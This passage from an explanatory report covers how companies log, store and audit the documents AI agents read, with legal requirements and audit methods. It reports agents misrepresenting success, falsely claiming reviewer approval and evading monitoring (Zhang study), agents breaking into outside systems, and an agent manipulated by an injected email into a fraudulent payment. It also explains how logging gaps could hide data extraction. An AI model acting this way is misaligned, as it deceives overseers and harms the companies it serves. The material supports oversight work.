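| Redact the text before storing it | Everything the redaction missed | Read the rest, but not replay the exact step | It may remove the evidence |
| Store only a hash | The hash, and any text that is easy to guess | Confirm a copy found elsewhere | Nobody can recover the text from the hash |
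| Encrypt the text under separate keys | Nothing readable without the keys | Read and replay the entries they have keys for | Somebody has to guard the keys |
| Encrypt it, then destroy the key | Nothing readable | Afterwards, only check the entry and its hash | The loss is permanent |

Halo-record hashes the values an agent passes to its tools and keeps a summary, redacted using patterns that match common kinds of secret and personal data. These patterns work well for card numbers but badly for a sentence about somebody's illness. A pattern for bank accounts would also remove account B from the email, which is the detail the auditor most needs.

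A thief can guess a file's contents, hash each guess and compare the result with the stored hash, even if, as Sharif writes, nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. Suppose the staff file is a standard letter in which only the salary is unknown. If the salary is a whole number of euros between 20,000 and 200,000, the thief has only about 180,000 letters to try, which takes a computer less than a second. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, and keeping the salt with the encrypted text.

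Encryption is the best default for records that an auditor may need to replay. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and can disclose single events. If each document had its own key, the company could let an auditor read the email and the stored note but not the staff file. The engineers who run the log shouldn't hold the keys.

A record can leak information even when its content stays private. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the identifiers linking a run across several companies can reveal who took part and roughly how large the task was. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only a named auditor can read it. Even a bare hash in a public log shows that something happened at a particular time.

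### Erasure and the unalterable log

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. If the employee described in R5 makes such a request and the company deletes the entry for R5, the chain breaks at the next entry, as it would if a fraudster had deleted it.

Sharif proposes replacing the entry's content with a "tombstone", a note that it has been deleted. The tombstone also stores the original entry's hash so that a checker can accept the break. This weakens the protection against tampering, because anyone with permission to write tombstones could replace the entry for the fraudulent email and give an erasure request as the reason. The auditor would see the deletion but couldn't tell from the log whether anyone had made the request. A company that uses tombstones should therefore require a second person's signature on each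 one and keep the request itself elsewhere.

It is better to keep the content out of the chain from the start:

`h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ details of entry i ‖ H(salt ‖ content i) )`

The company stores the content and the salt separately, and can delete both without changing any value in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, uses a similar design. Its chain covers hashes of the content. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content but never deletes the entry. It then records the removal in the chain as a new event, so nobody can remove content without leaving a trace.

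Destroying an encryption key has the same effect as deleting the text, and also makes every backup copy unreadable at once. It fails if a copy of the key survives. It also works badly for documents about several people. If a staff list names 40 employees and one of them asks for erasure, destroying the key removes the evidence about all 40. The company could instead store a new version without that person and destroy the old key, but a replay would no longer use the text that the model received.

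The details that stay in the chain may be personal data too. An entry showing that employee 118's agent opened a particular colleague's staff file reveals something about both people. The company should use internal codes in the chain and keep the list of names separately, where it can delete them. It should never put personal data on a public blockchain, because nobody can remove it.

### Forty gigabytes a day

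Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, with 200 reads per run and 20 KB of text per read:

`200 × 20 KB × 10,000 = 40 GB a day`

This comes to 14.6 TB a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's text would cost about $290 a month, which is a small expense for a company with that many runs.

The figure assumes that the software stores each read once. Many agents resend the whole conversation with every query, so a log that saves every query in full stores the first read up to 200 times. If the agent makes one query after each read, the log saves 20 KB after the first, 40 KB after the second, and so on:

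`20 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 402 MB per run`

For 10,000 runs, that is about 4 TB a day, a hundred times as much. To avoid this, the software can save each new piece of text once and, for each query, record only what it added or removed since the previous one. An auditor can then rebuild any query exactly.

Removing duplicates across runs saves more space, because agents read the same policies and price lists every day. The software stores each text under its hash and skips any text whose hash is already in the store. If three-quarters of the reads repeat earlier text, 40 GB falls to 10 GB. Removing duplicates this way conflicts with giving each run its own encryption key, because the same text encrypted under two keys looks like two different texts. Using one key per distinct text avoids the conflict.

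Searching the log is harder than storing it. After an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators faced about 17,600 actions over five days and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Zorz calculated that a person reviewing one action a minute would need 12 days without a break.

### Sampling, and reads before consequential actions

A random sample of traces can answer questions about frequency, such as how often agents open staff files, but it is nearly useless for explaining a particular payment. If the company keeps 1% of runs and a fraudster's email affects five, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is

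`1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%`

The alternative is to keep all the text read in any run that takes a consequential action. The software holds the text temporarily, and deletes it after the run if the agent has made no payment, changed no record and sent nothing outside the company. It still keeps a short entry for every read, with the identifier, hash, time and principals. The following figures ignore duplicates, and assume that 5% of runs include a consequential action and that an entry takes 1 KB:

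| What the company keeps | Storage per day | Can the auditor replay the €9,400 payment? |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 40 GB | Yes |
| All text from a random 1% of runs | 0.4 GB | Probably not: a 1% chance |
| All text from runs with consequential actions, and short entries for the rest | About 4 GB | Yes |

The third policy is the best choice for most companies, though it doesn't reduce storage for an agent that makes a payment in every run. It also depends on a sensible list of consequential actions. The list should include handing text to another agent and saving a note to memory, since the session that produced the note about approvals (R4) may have done nothing else important. The policy still doesn't keep the text behind a harmful failure to act, such as when an agent reads a warning and tells nobody.

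Whatever its retention policy, the company should log which runs have had their text deleted and under which rule. Otherwise an auditor can't tell an ordinary deletion from a cover-up.

Retention periods raise a similar problem with memory. Some laws set minimum periods, and Sharif recommends at least 12 months from the end of a session for high-risk systems, but a note can stay in use for longer. If an agent saved R4 fourteen months before the payment, a company with a 12-month limit would have deleted the text the agent read when it wrote the note. The company could keep that text for as long as the note is in use, but it would also keep any personal data in the text for longer. A safer option is to have someone check the note against the current finance policy before the text expires, and record who confirmed it.

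## What laws and standards require

Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, regulate certain AI systems and require them to produce logs. Others protect one kind of data, such as medical records, and require a log of access, whether by a person or a program. For either kind of law, a company needs to know whom it binds, whether it requires logging reads and in what detail, whether the company must link those reads to actions, and how long it must keep the log.

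None of the rules below clearly covers the €9,400 payment. Paying suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the company isn't subject to the rules for police forces or hospitals, and the payment card rules don't cover account B, which is a bank account. Ordinary bookkeeping and data protection law still applies, but most of the logging an investigator would want is voluntary.

### The AI Act's logging duty

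The Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If the company in the payment example also used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk.

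The rule itself is short. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after sale
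- helping the deployer, the organization that uses it, to monitor its operation

The level of traceability has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Article 12 doesn't mention documents, retrieved text or tool results, so whether the hiring agent must log each CV it opens depends on these three purposes. It very likely must, because if the agent confused two applicants, or obeyed an instruction that one of them had hidden in a CV, nobody could identify the problem without knowing which CVs it had read. The agent has much less reason to log each time it checks the office's opening hours. The article doesn't require the company to store the text or link the read to the agent's ranking in either case.

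### Remote biometric identification

Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. At a minimum, the system must be able to log:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database against which it checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

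If a camera at a station checks 40,000 faces and finds 12 matches, the log has to contain the input for those 12 but not for the other 39,988. This protects the privacy of people the police weren't looking for, but it also means an auditor can't use the log to find wanted people the system missed.

The third item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a link between a read and its result, but that link doesn't extend to what the police did after the match. Article 12 also doesn't mention the database's version. If the police add and remove faces every day, an auditor can't tell from the database's name alone whether a particular person was in it at the time of the search.

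Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the Act also requires police who search recorded footage to document each use in the relevant police file. They must show that record to the supervisory authorities on request, except for sensitive operational details.

### How long to keep the logs, and which ones

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (see the text of Article 19 at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Six months could be too short for the hiring agent if rejected applicants have longer to sue. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

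Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the hiring agent and holds its logs, the deployer may have no logs to keep. Flux Point Studios, which sells logging tools, warns that relying on the vendor alone is risky because a system is often in use for longer than the vendor's contract lasts. A deployer should therefore get the right to export the logs and use it before the contract ends. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use counts as both provider and deployer.

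Articles 19 and 26 also refer to logs that the AI system itself generates. A mail server's access log or a kernel's record of opened files would probably not count, unless the provider had made it part of the system. A company that keeps only what the Act requires could therefore lose these logs, which are an independent check on the agent's own log.

### The new dates

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The regulation cites delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

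Some systems will have longer, or may never face the full duties:

- Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. If they are intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- For systems built into products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product safety law already provides equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.
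- Machinery moves to its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including on logs, by 2 August 2028.

The first exemption is hard to apply to agents. A provider may replace the underlying language model every few months, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that is a significant change of design. There is a good case for treating the replacement as one, because a new model can respond differently to the same document. The Commission could sensibly settle the question in the guidelines it has to issue on Articles 12 and 26.

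### ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI logging

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards, and the main one is ISO/IEC 24970. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and shows the European version also at the final-draft stage.

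Following ISO/IEC 24970 would not by itself establish compliance with the Act. Companies get a "presumption of conformity" if they follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for that purpose. The planned harmonised standard for logging is EN 18229-1, which refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical detail. EN 18229-1 is further behind than ISO/IEC 24970. The British standards body released a draft for comment on 28 May 2026, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In October the Commission listed another AI standard, EN 18286, but it covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

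iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* reproduces much of an earlier draft, on which national bodies began voting in November 2025. Its central rule is that risk determines which events a system logs. The draft comes close to naming reads when it lists "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data" among the possible sources of information. But it introduces the list with "can include", and in ISO's drafting rules "can" expresses a possibility, while "shall" expresses a requirement. A provider could therefore follow the draft without logging every read.

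The draft similarly requires a system to make events traceable to one another only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. For the hiring agent, a link between a CV and the resulting rank would probably meet all three conditions. A provider could more easily argue that it isn't feasible to link the rank to each of 200 earlier reads.

The provider's technical documentation has to explain and justify, where applicable, how the provider decided which events are relevant and which to log. This less conspicuous requirement may be more useful to auditors, because a provider that chose not to log CVs would have to write down why, and an auditor could challenge the reason. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so these choices will need revision.

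The required log contents mainly concern faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity, retries, fallback steps and recovery, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The fraudulent email in the payment example caused no error, so these fields would reveal little about it. The draft also has triggers for unusual inputs and possible attacks, but a polite notice of new bank details might not set off either.

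### Police data: logging the reason for a read

The clearest rule on logging reads is Article 25 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. It requires automated systems to log every "consultation" of that data, as well as its collection, alteration, disclosure, combination and erasure. The log must show the date, time and justification for each consultation and, as far as possible, who made it. National laws put the directive into effect, and some countries could give older databases extra time to comply, but the last possible deadline passed on 6 May 2026.

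Suppose a detective asks an agent to find the owner of a car, and the agent looks up 30 people. Each lookup is a consultation. According to the directive's preamble, it should be possible to establish the justification for a consultation from the identity of the person who consulted the data. A supervisor could confirm that the detective was working on the case. This method fails if all detectives use the agent through one shared account.

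The agent could write a reason for each lookup instead, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any search. Reasons written by people can be unreliable too. The UK copied the justification requirement into its own law but removed it in 2025, after the government argued that officers who misuse a database are unlikely to record their real reason. A case number that the software copies from the detective's request would be better evidence than a reason the agent writes, though it still wouldn't explain why the case required 30 lookups.

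The directive requires logs to link a read to the reason for it, but an auditor of agents usually also wants to know what the read led to. A log can satisfy Article 25 without showing whether the agent used any of the 30 records.

Article 25 also allows the police to use the log only to check that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to protect the data and in criminal proceedings. They probably could not use it to train a better agent. The directive sets no retention period, so national law or the authority has to set one.

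### Medical records: HIPAA

In the US, the Security Rule of HIPAA, the health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle electronic health data for them. Its audit controls standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use such data. A separate provision requires regular review of the records.

The rule doesn't explicitly include reads in "activity" or specify any log fields. A hospital system that logged changes to patients' records but not who opened the records would be hard to defend, since improper viewing is an obvious privacy risk. But the rule leaves open whether the log must identify the exact note an agent read or only the patient's file.

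Because the rule covers systems that "contain or use" health data, a hospital whose agent reads a patient's file needs audit controls on the agent's system as well as on the records database. The agent's log also needs them if it stores the text of the file.

The Security Rule requires organizations to keep certain documentation for six years, including security policies and records of actions the rule requires them to document. Some organizations also keep audit logs for six years to be safe, but the rule doesn't clearly require this for every raw log entry.

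In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter version, which creates no duties unless the department adopts it. It would require real-time recording of activity, and would expressly define activity to include accessing and copying health data. This would remove most of the doubt about whether reads must be recorded, but a hospital still wouldn't have to show which record had influenced an agent's recommendation.

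### Card data: PCI DSS

PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. It is binding through contracts with banks and card companies, and a firm that handles card payments usually can't avoid it. Requirement 10 is the most precise of these rules about the content of a log entry. The firm must log all individual users' access to cardholder data, and each entry must include:

- the user
- the type of event
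- the date and time
- whether it succeeded
- where it originated
- the data, system component or service affected

The firm must protect the logs from alteration and keep them for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

These entries would show an auditor that a customer-service agent had opened a particular card record at 10:05, but not which fields reached the model, which version of the record it received, or what the agent did afterwards. The word "user" may also not cover an agent, because the introduction to Requirement 10 mentions employees, contractors and other third parties, but not software that chooses its own actions. A firm should log both the agent and the person it acts for.

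Logging an agent's full context can violate PCI DSS, which requires firms to make stored card numbers unreadable and generally prohibits them from keeping a card's security code after the payment is authorized. Firms have to remove or mask these details before storing the text, even though an exact replay would need them.

### NIST's controls and its work on agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use for most of their systems and that many companies adopt voluntarily. Its "AU" family covers audit logs:

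- AU-2 has the organization choose which types of event to log.
- AU-3 requires each entry to show what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, along with the people, programs or items involved.
- AU-11 has the organization set its own retention period.
- AU-12 requires the system to produce the entries that the organization has chosen.

An agency could therefore decide not to log reads, but it would have to explain why the events it does log are enough to investigate an incident. An optional addition to AU-12 covers the parameters of queries on personal data. With this addition, a log would include an agent's search terms but not the rows the search returned.

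Systems with the highest security rating must also combine records from different components into a single trail with matching times, which helps an auditor put an agent's reads and actions in order. For these systems, AU-10 also requires evidence that a person, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed certain actions. This phrase fits agents well, although NIST wrote it before they were common.

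NIST's 2026 draft on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, also covers logging, but it is only a proposal for work and a request for comments, so it imposes no requirements. Since 2025, NIST has also been adapting the SP 800-53 controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Must reads be logged? | Required detail | Link to actions | Minimum period | Binding on |
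|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general rule | If relevant to risk or monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | 6 months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, for inputs that led to a match | Input, database, period of use, people who verified the result | From input to match | 6 months | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 |
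| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | If the risk calls for it | Mainly errors and their context | If needed for risk, relevant and feasible | None fixed | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Yes | Time, justification and, if possible, the person | To the reason for the read only | None fixed | Police and other criminal justice authorities, through national law |
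| HIPAA Security Rule | Implied by "activity" | Not specified | No | Not clearly set for logs | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors |
| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | Yes, for individual users' access to card data | Six fields | No | 12 months | Firms that handle card data, by contract |
| NIST SP 800-53 | If the organization selects them | Event, time, place, source, outcome, identities | By time, for the highest-rated systems | Set by the organization | US federal agencies |

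### Do the rules require full reconstruction?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs at a level proportionate to the system's purpose. Vendors of logging products often imply that the law requires a company to be able to reconstruct everything an agent decided. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* summarizes the article accurately, but the product it offers for complying with the Act, a log of "every inference step" with "reconstruction data for forensic review", is designed to meet a much stronger requirement.

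A serious argument for the broad reading is that Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, and many of an agent's risks come from what it reads. The Act's definition of "input data", quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, includes data that a system acquires directly, so a CV that the hiring agent opens by itself is as much an input as one that an employee uploads. If the agent ranks an applicant last because of a false statement in an old email, a log without the email doesn't reveal the risk. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can also demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer with no record of the inputs would have trouble giving an honest explanation.

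The wording supports a narrower reading. Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" and the recording of "relevant" events, which makes little sense if every event must be logged. The legislators could require specific inputs, as they did for biometric systems, but even there they required only those that led to a match. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements, which is far less than a replay of each step. ISO/IEC 24970 might have required more, but the 2025 draft makes links between events conditional on risk and feasibility.

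The narrower interpretation is better. It still requires a record of the reads by a high-risk agent that could plausibly cause harm, which for the hiring agent probably includes every CV and every message about an applicant. It doesn't require the company to keep the entire context of every model call or to establish which read changed the result. The other rules are further from requiring reconstruction, because a hospital or card processor can comply with a log that records access but not the agent's later decisions.

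Even the broad reading would let an auditor see only what an agent read, not whether it influenced what the agent did, because none of these rules requires a company to replay decisions. A company may still have good reason to keep what a replay needs, because courts and insurers as well as regulators will look to the log after an incident, as Agent Liability EU points out.

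## How auditors test and use the record

An auditor must test whether the read log is complete before using it to explain the €9,400 payment. If some reads are missing from the log, the absence of an entry doesn't prove that the agent never read something.

### Defining the scope

The auditor lists the agents and period under review, the accounts the agents use, and the data those accounts can access. The list of data should come from the agents' actual permissions rather than a description of their jobs. For example, this payment agent could open staff files, which it wouldn't be expected to need (R5).

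An audit can miss serious incidents if its scope is too narrow. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs it believed could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident.

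Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works, though four cases are a small test.

### Matching two logs in both directions

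The auditor next picks a period, perhaps a week, and matches the agent's log against the data source's log using message numbers, hashes or trace identifiers. The auditor has to check that each entry in either log has a match in the other, because reads that the agent's software failed to log would appear only in the source's log.

| In the agent's log | In the source's log | Possible explanations |
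|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both logs recorded the read |
| No | Yes | A script made the read, the agent's software failed to log it, or somebody else used the agent's account |
| Yes | No | The agent used a saved copy, or the source's log was off, exempted the account or combined several reads |
| No | No | There was no read, or both logs missed it |

A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. Exchange usually logs repeated access to the same message within an hour only once, so the agent's log might have three entries for the email (R3) and Exchange's only one. The auditor should investigate examples of each kind of mismatch until they can explain it.

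A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how many reads both logs missed. If the agent's log has a reads, the source's log has b, and m appear in both, the true total is about

`N ≈ a × b / m`

Suppose the agent's log has 940 reads of the mailbox, the mail server's log has 970, and 930 match. The formula gives an estimated total of about 980.4 reads. Since 980 appear in at least one log, probably no more than one or two are missing from both. But the formula assumes that a read missing from one log is no more likely than other reads to be missing from the second. That assumption fails when a script reads a local copy of the supplier list, because neither log covers such reads.

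### Planted test files

The auditor can also create reads whose log entries they can predict:

1. Put a test file in each data source, with a phrase that appears nowhere else.
2. Give the agent tasks that require these files, and cover every route: a direct tool call, a search, a script, a file loaded at the start of a session, a saved note and a sub-agent.
3. Add some harder cases, such as a file that the employee isn't allowed to open, one that is too long for the context, and a second read from a saved copy.
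4. Wait until the log's normal delay has passed, then look for the entries.
5. Check each entry's file identifier, version, part read, principal and stage.

The long file is a particularly useful test when the phrase is near the end, because the software should cut the phrase off before the text reaches the model. A log entry showing that the model received the whole file would then be wrong, even though the agent's log and the document store's log would both show that the file was read.

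The auditor should choose the files without telling the people who run the log, so that nobody can add the expected entries by hand. An agent might try to pay a fictitious supplier in the test data, so it is safer to test on a copy of the system with the same logging settings and a simulated bank than on the live one.

### Documented events that never appeared

A vendor's documentation may list events that its software doesn't log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, then compared the log with Microsoft's documentation and found that four types of event were missing from the log.

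The missing events were administrative, but they affect the record of reads. One of them should have been logged when somebody switched off an agent's conversation log. A person with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement, switched off that log and published the new version without creating the documented entries. They could then have extracted data through the agent as an anonymous user. Copilot's ordinary interaction log wouldn't have recorded the extraction either, because it covers only logged-in users.

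Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and its researchers confirmed in October that all four events were working. In November, two were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix, but the events remained unreliable. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. An auditor who tested only in October would have passed all four events, so the test should run regularly and after every major update.

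Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that this event was being logged as intended and changed the documentation to match. Auditors should keep a dated copy of the documentation they test against, since later versions may describe different behaviour.

### Tracing actions back and files forward

Once the log has passed these tests, the auditor can sample in two directions. To test whether the company can explain what its agents do, the auditor chooses some actions and traces each one back to the reads before it. If the actions are payments, the auditor should draw the sample from the bank's list, because a payment missing from the agent's log would never appear in a sample drawn from that log. For each payment, the auditor looks for the run, the text in the model's context, the version of each source, the person who made the request and any approval.

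Real Story Group's *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4* describes a case in which this would have failed. The firm, which advises companies on marketing technology, had a client whose agent recommended weekly advertising plans. In the third week, the agent recommended investing heavily in a channel the client had decided to avoid. The log showed calls to a research tool and a budget tool, but not which data had led to the choice or whether the agent had the current channel policy. The team spent two days reconstructing the decision, and by then the plan had already gone to stakeholders. A record of which policy version the agent had would have immediately shown whether it was current.

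To test whether sensitive data has gone where it shouldn't, the auditor starts instead with some sensitive files. They list every read of those files from the document store's log and follow each read into the agent's run. They then search later messages, saved notes and uploads for the files' contents. For the staff file, this would show whether any of its text left the company, even if the payment looked normal.

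### How many items to check

The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as an exception, for example a payment for which the log lacks the text of any document in the model's context. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items include no exception is

`(1 − p)ⁿ`

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. The smallest samples that achieve this for failure rates of 5% and 1% are 59 and 299:

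`0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485`

`0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495`

If an auditor tests 59 items and finds no exceptions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 299 items and no exceptions, they can conclude that it is below 1%. If one of the 59 items is an exception, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 8%. To support a rate below 5% despite one exception, they would have needed to plan a sample of 93 items.

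The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, as long as the sample is a small part of it. But a low rate can still mean many failures. If the agent makes 3,000 payments a month, a rate just below 1% means almost 30 faulty ones.

Faults in logs also tend to occur together. A log might contain every mailbox read but no script reads, and a random sample of 59 reads might include no script reads. It is better to check 59 reads for each route, or 354 for the six routes in the test with planted files.

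A sample of 59 from 3,000 payments has only about a 2% chance of including the €9,400 payment, so the auditor should also examine every payment made soon after a change of bank details.

### The audit of the €9,400 payment

Suppose the log passes its tests, the company has kept everything an auditor needs, and the agent's written reasoning also mentions the €10,000 limit. The auditor can grade each finding as "recorded", "inferred" or "declared", much like the links in a provenance graph. "Recorded" corresponds to an instrumented link. The replay figures are the invented ones from earlier.

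| Finding | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sent €9,400 to account B | The bank's record | Recorded |
| The agent changed the supplier's account from A to B before paying | The database's log and both versions of the supplier's record | Recorded |
| The agent used employee 118's authority | The delegated token in the database's log | Recorded |
| All five reads were in the context when the agent requested the change | The saved text of the model request | Recorded |
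| Nobody approved the payment | No entry in the approval log | Inferred |
| Account number B came from the email | It appears in nothing else the agent read | Inferred |
| The email led the agent to pay account B | The agent paid B in 20 of 20 replays with the email and 0 of 20 without it | Inferred |
| The note led the agent to skip approval | The agent skipped it in 19 of 20 replays with the note and 3 of 20 without it | Inferred |
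| The agent skipped approval because the sum was under €10,000 | The agent's written reasoning | Declared |

The auditor can state the four recorded findings without hedging, but should word the third carefully because the token doesn't show that the employee wanted the bank details changed.

The auditor infers where the account number came from, but the text match is strong enough to state the origin without qualification. Whether the auditor can say that nobody approved the payment depends on how reliably the approval log records approvals. If the auditor has made some test approvals and all of them appeared in the log, they can fairly conclude that nobody approved the payment. Without such a test, they should write only that the log contains no approval.

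The auditor needs replays to determine what the email and the note changed. The auditor could write that the note greatly increased the chance of a skipped approval, and that without it the agent probably would not have skipped approval in this run (about 84%, based on the replays). The agent's explanation is consistent with the replays, and the auditor can quote it as what the agent wrote. If the company couldn't replay the decision, this explanation would be the only evidence of the note's effect, and the auditor would have to report the cause as undetermined.

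Auditors may not need a replay to find that the payment broke a rule. If the company requires a second approval for payments to recently changed accounts, this payment broke the rule whether or not the note was the reason.

The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to establish whether the email was false, which only the supplier can confirm, and whether an approval step would have stopped the payment. A manager who saw the same convincing email might have approved the payment, so the auditor can't simply attribute the €9,400 loss to the note.

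### Four million reads a week

Hospitals have for years logged far more reads than anyone can review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes the University of Michigan Health System, whose records software logged over 4 million accesses in one week. Each entry contained the time, the employee, the patient and a code for the action. Hospitals generally let many employees open records they have no reason to see, because locking a doctor out in an emergency could harm a patient. They rely on the log to detect misuse, but staff mostly review it after a complaint or when the patient is famous.

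Fabbri and LeFevre's method looks for a reason for each access elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened Alice's record. The general form of such a reason is a "template", which is a database query that must form a path from the patient to the employee. For appointments, the conditions are:

`Log.Patient = Appointments.Patient AND Appointments.Doctor = Log.User`

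A longer path could go through a department. If Bob had an appointment with Dr. Mike, and Dr. Dave works in the same department as Dr. Mike, the query connects Bob with Dr. Dave. Alice's appointment with some other doctor isn't a valid explanation, because it doesn't connect her with Dr. Dave.

An administrator can write these templates by hand, but the software can also search the database for paths that explain many accesses and propose those paths for review. Some useful connections aren't in the database, such as which nurses work with which doctors, so Fabbri and LeFevre also inferred groups of employees who work together. On a log of more than 4.5 million accesses, the method found an explanation for over 94%.

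This is a large reduction, but 6% of 4 million accesses a week is still 240,000. Reviewing each for one minute would take 4,000 hours a week, or 100 full-time reviewers. The hospital would have to sort the unexplained accesses further, perhaps by the sensitivity of the record.

An explained access isn't necessarily proper, either. One of the example templates treats an employee's earlier access as an explanation for a later one. This makes sense for continuing treatment, but someone who looked up a neighbour once would have an explanation for doing it again. An appointment for a broken wrist may explain why a doctor opened the record but not why they read the psychiatric notes.

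Other researchers have looked for unusual accesses instead. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a 2014 method that compared each employee's accesses with those of similar employees. The method could find outliers, but it used past data from a single site and ignored details such as the time of day. This comparison would be harder for an agent that hundreds of employees use through one account, because their different jobs would appear as one user's behaviour.

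### What counts as a reason for an agent

An agent has no appointments or patients of its own, so the path has to go through the person who gave it the task. For the payment agent, a template could require that the read belongs to the same run as a request, and that the request concerns the same supplier:

`Reads.Run = Requests.Run AND Reads.Supplier = Requests.Supplier`

A complete explanation would also need evidence that the employee had a reason to make the request, such as a purchase order. In the payment run, the template would explain the reads of the invoice (R1) and the supplier's record (R2). It wouldn't explain the read of the colleague's staff file, because nothing connects that file to the supplier. A reviewer would therefore find that read even though it had no effect on the payment.

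But the template would also explain why the agent opened the fraudulent email, since the email concerns the right supplier. The method tests whether the agent had a legitimate reason to open something, not whether the contents were true. If the software loads every note at the start of every run, "loaded automatically" explains why the agent read the stored note but doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the note should have been there.

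Some other possible reasons are too weak to accept:

- Another document told the agent to open the file. An attacker could write that document.
- The agent had opened the file before. An improper read would then justify all the later ones.
- The agent gave a reason, but nothing outside the agent confirms it.

Agents' own statements can be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In some of these sessions, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A reason should therefore come from a record that the agent can't write to, such as an appointment system, a purchase order or the employee's original request.

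The amount of data also matters. A request about one supplier explains why an agent opened that supplier's record, but not why it ran a search that returned 40 records. A hospital agent preparing a report might read 20,000 patients' files in an hour with one reason for all of them. The reviewer then has to decide, without help from the template, whether that reason covers so many files.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

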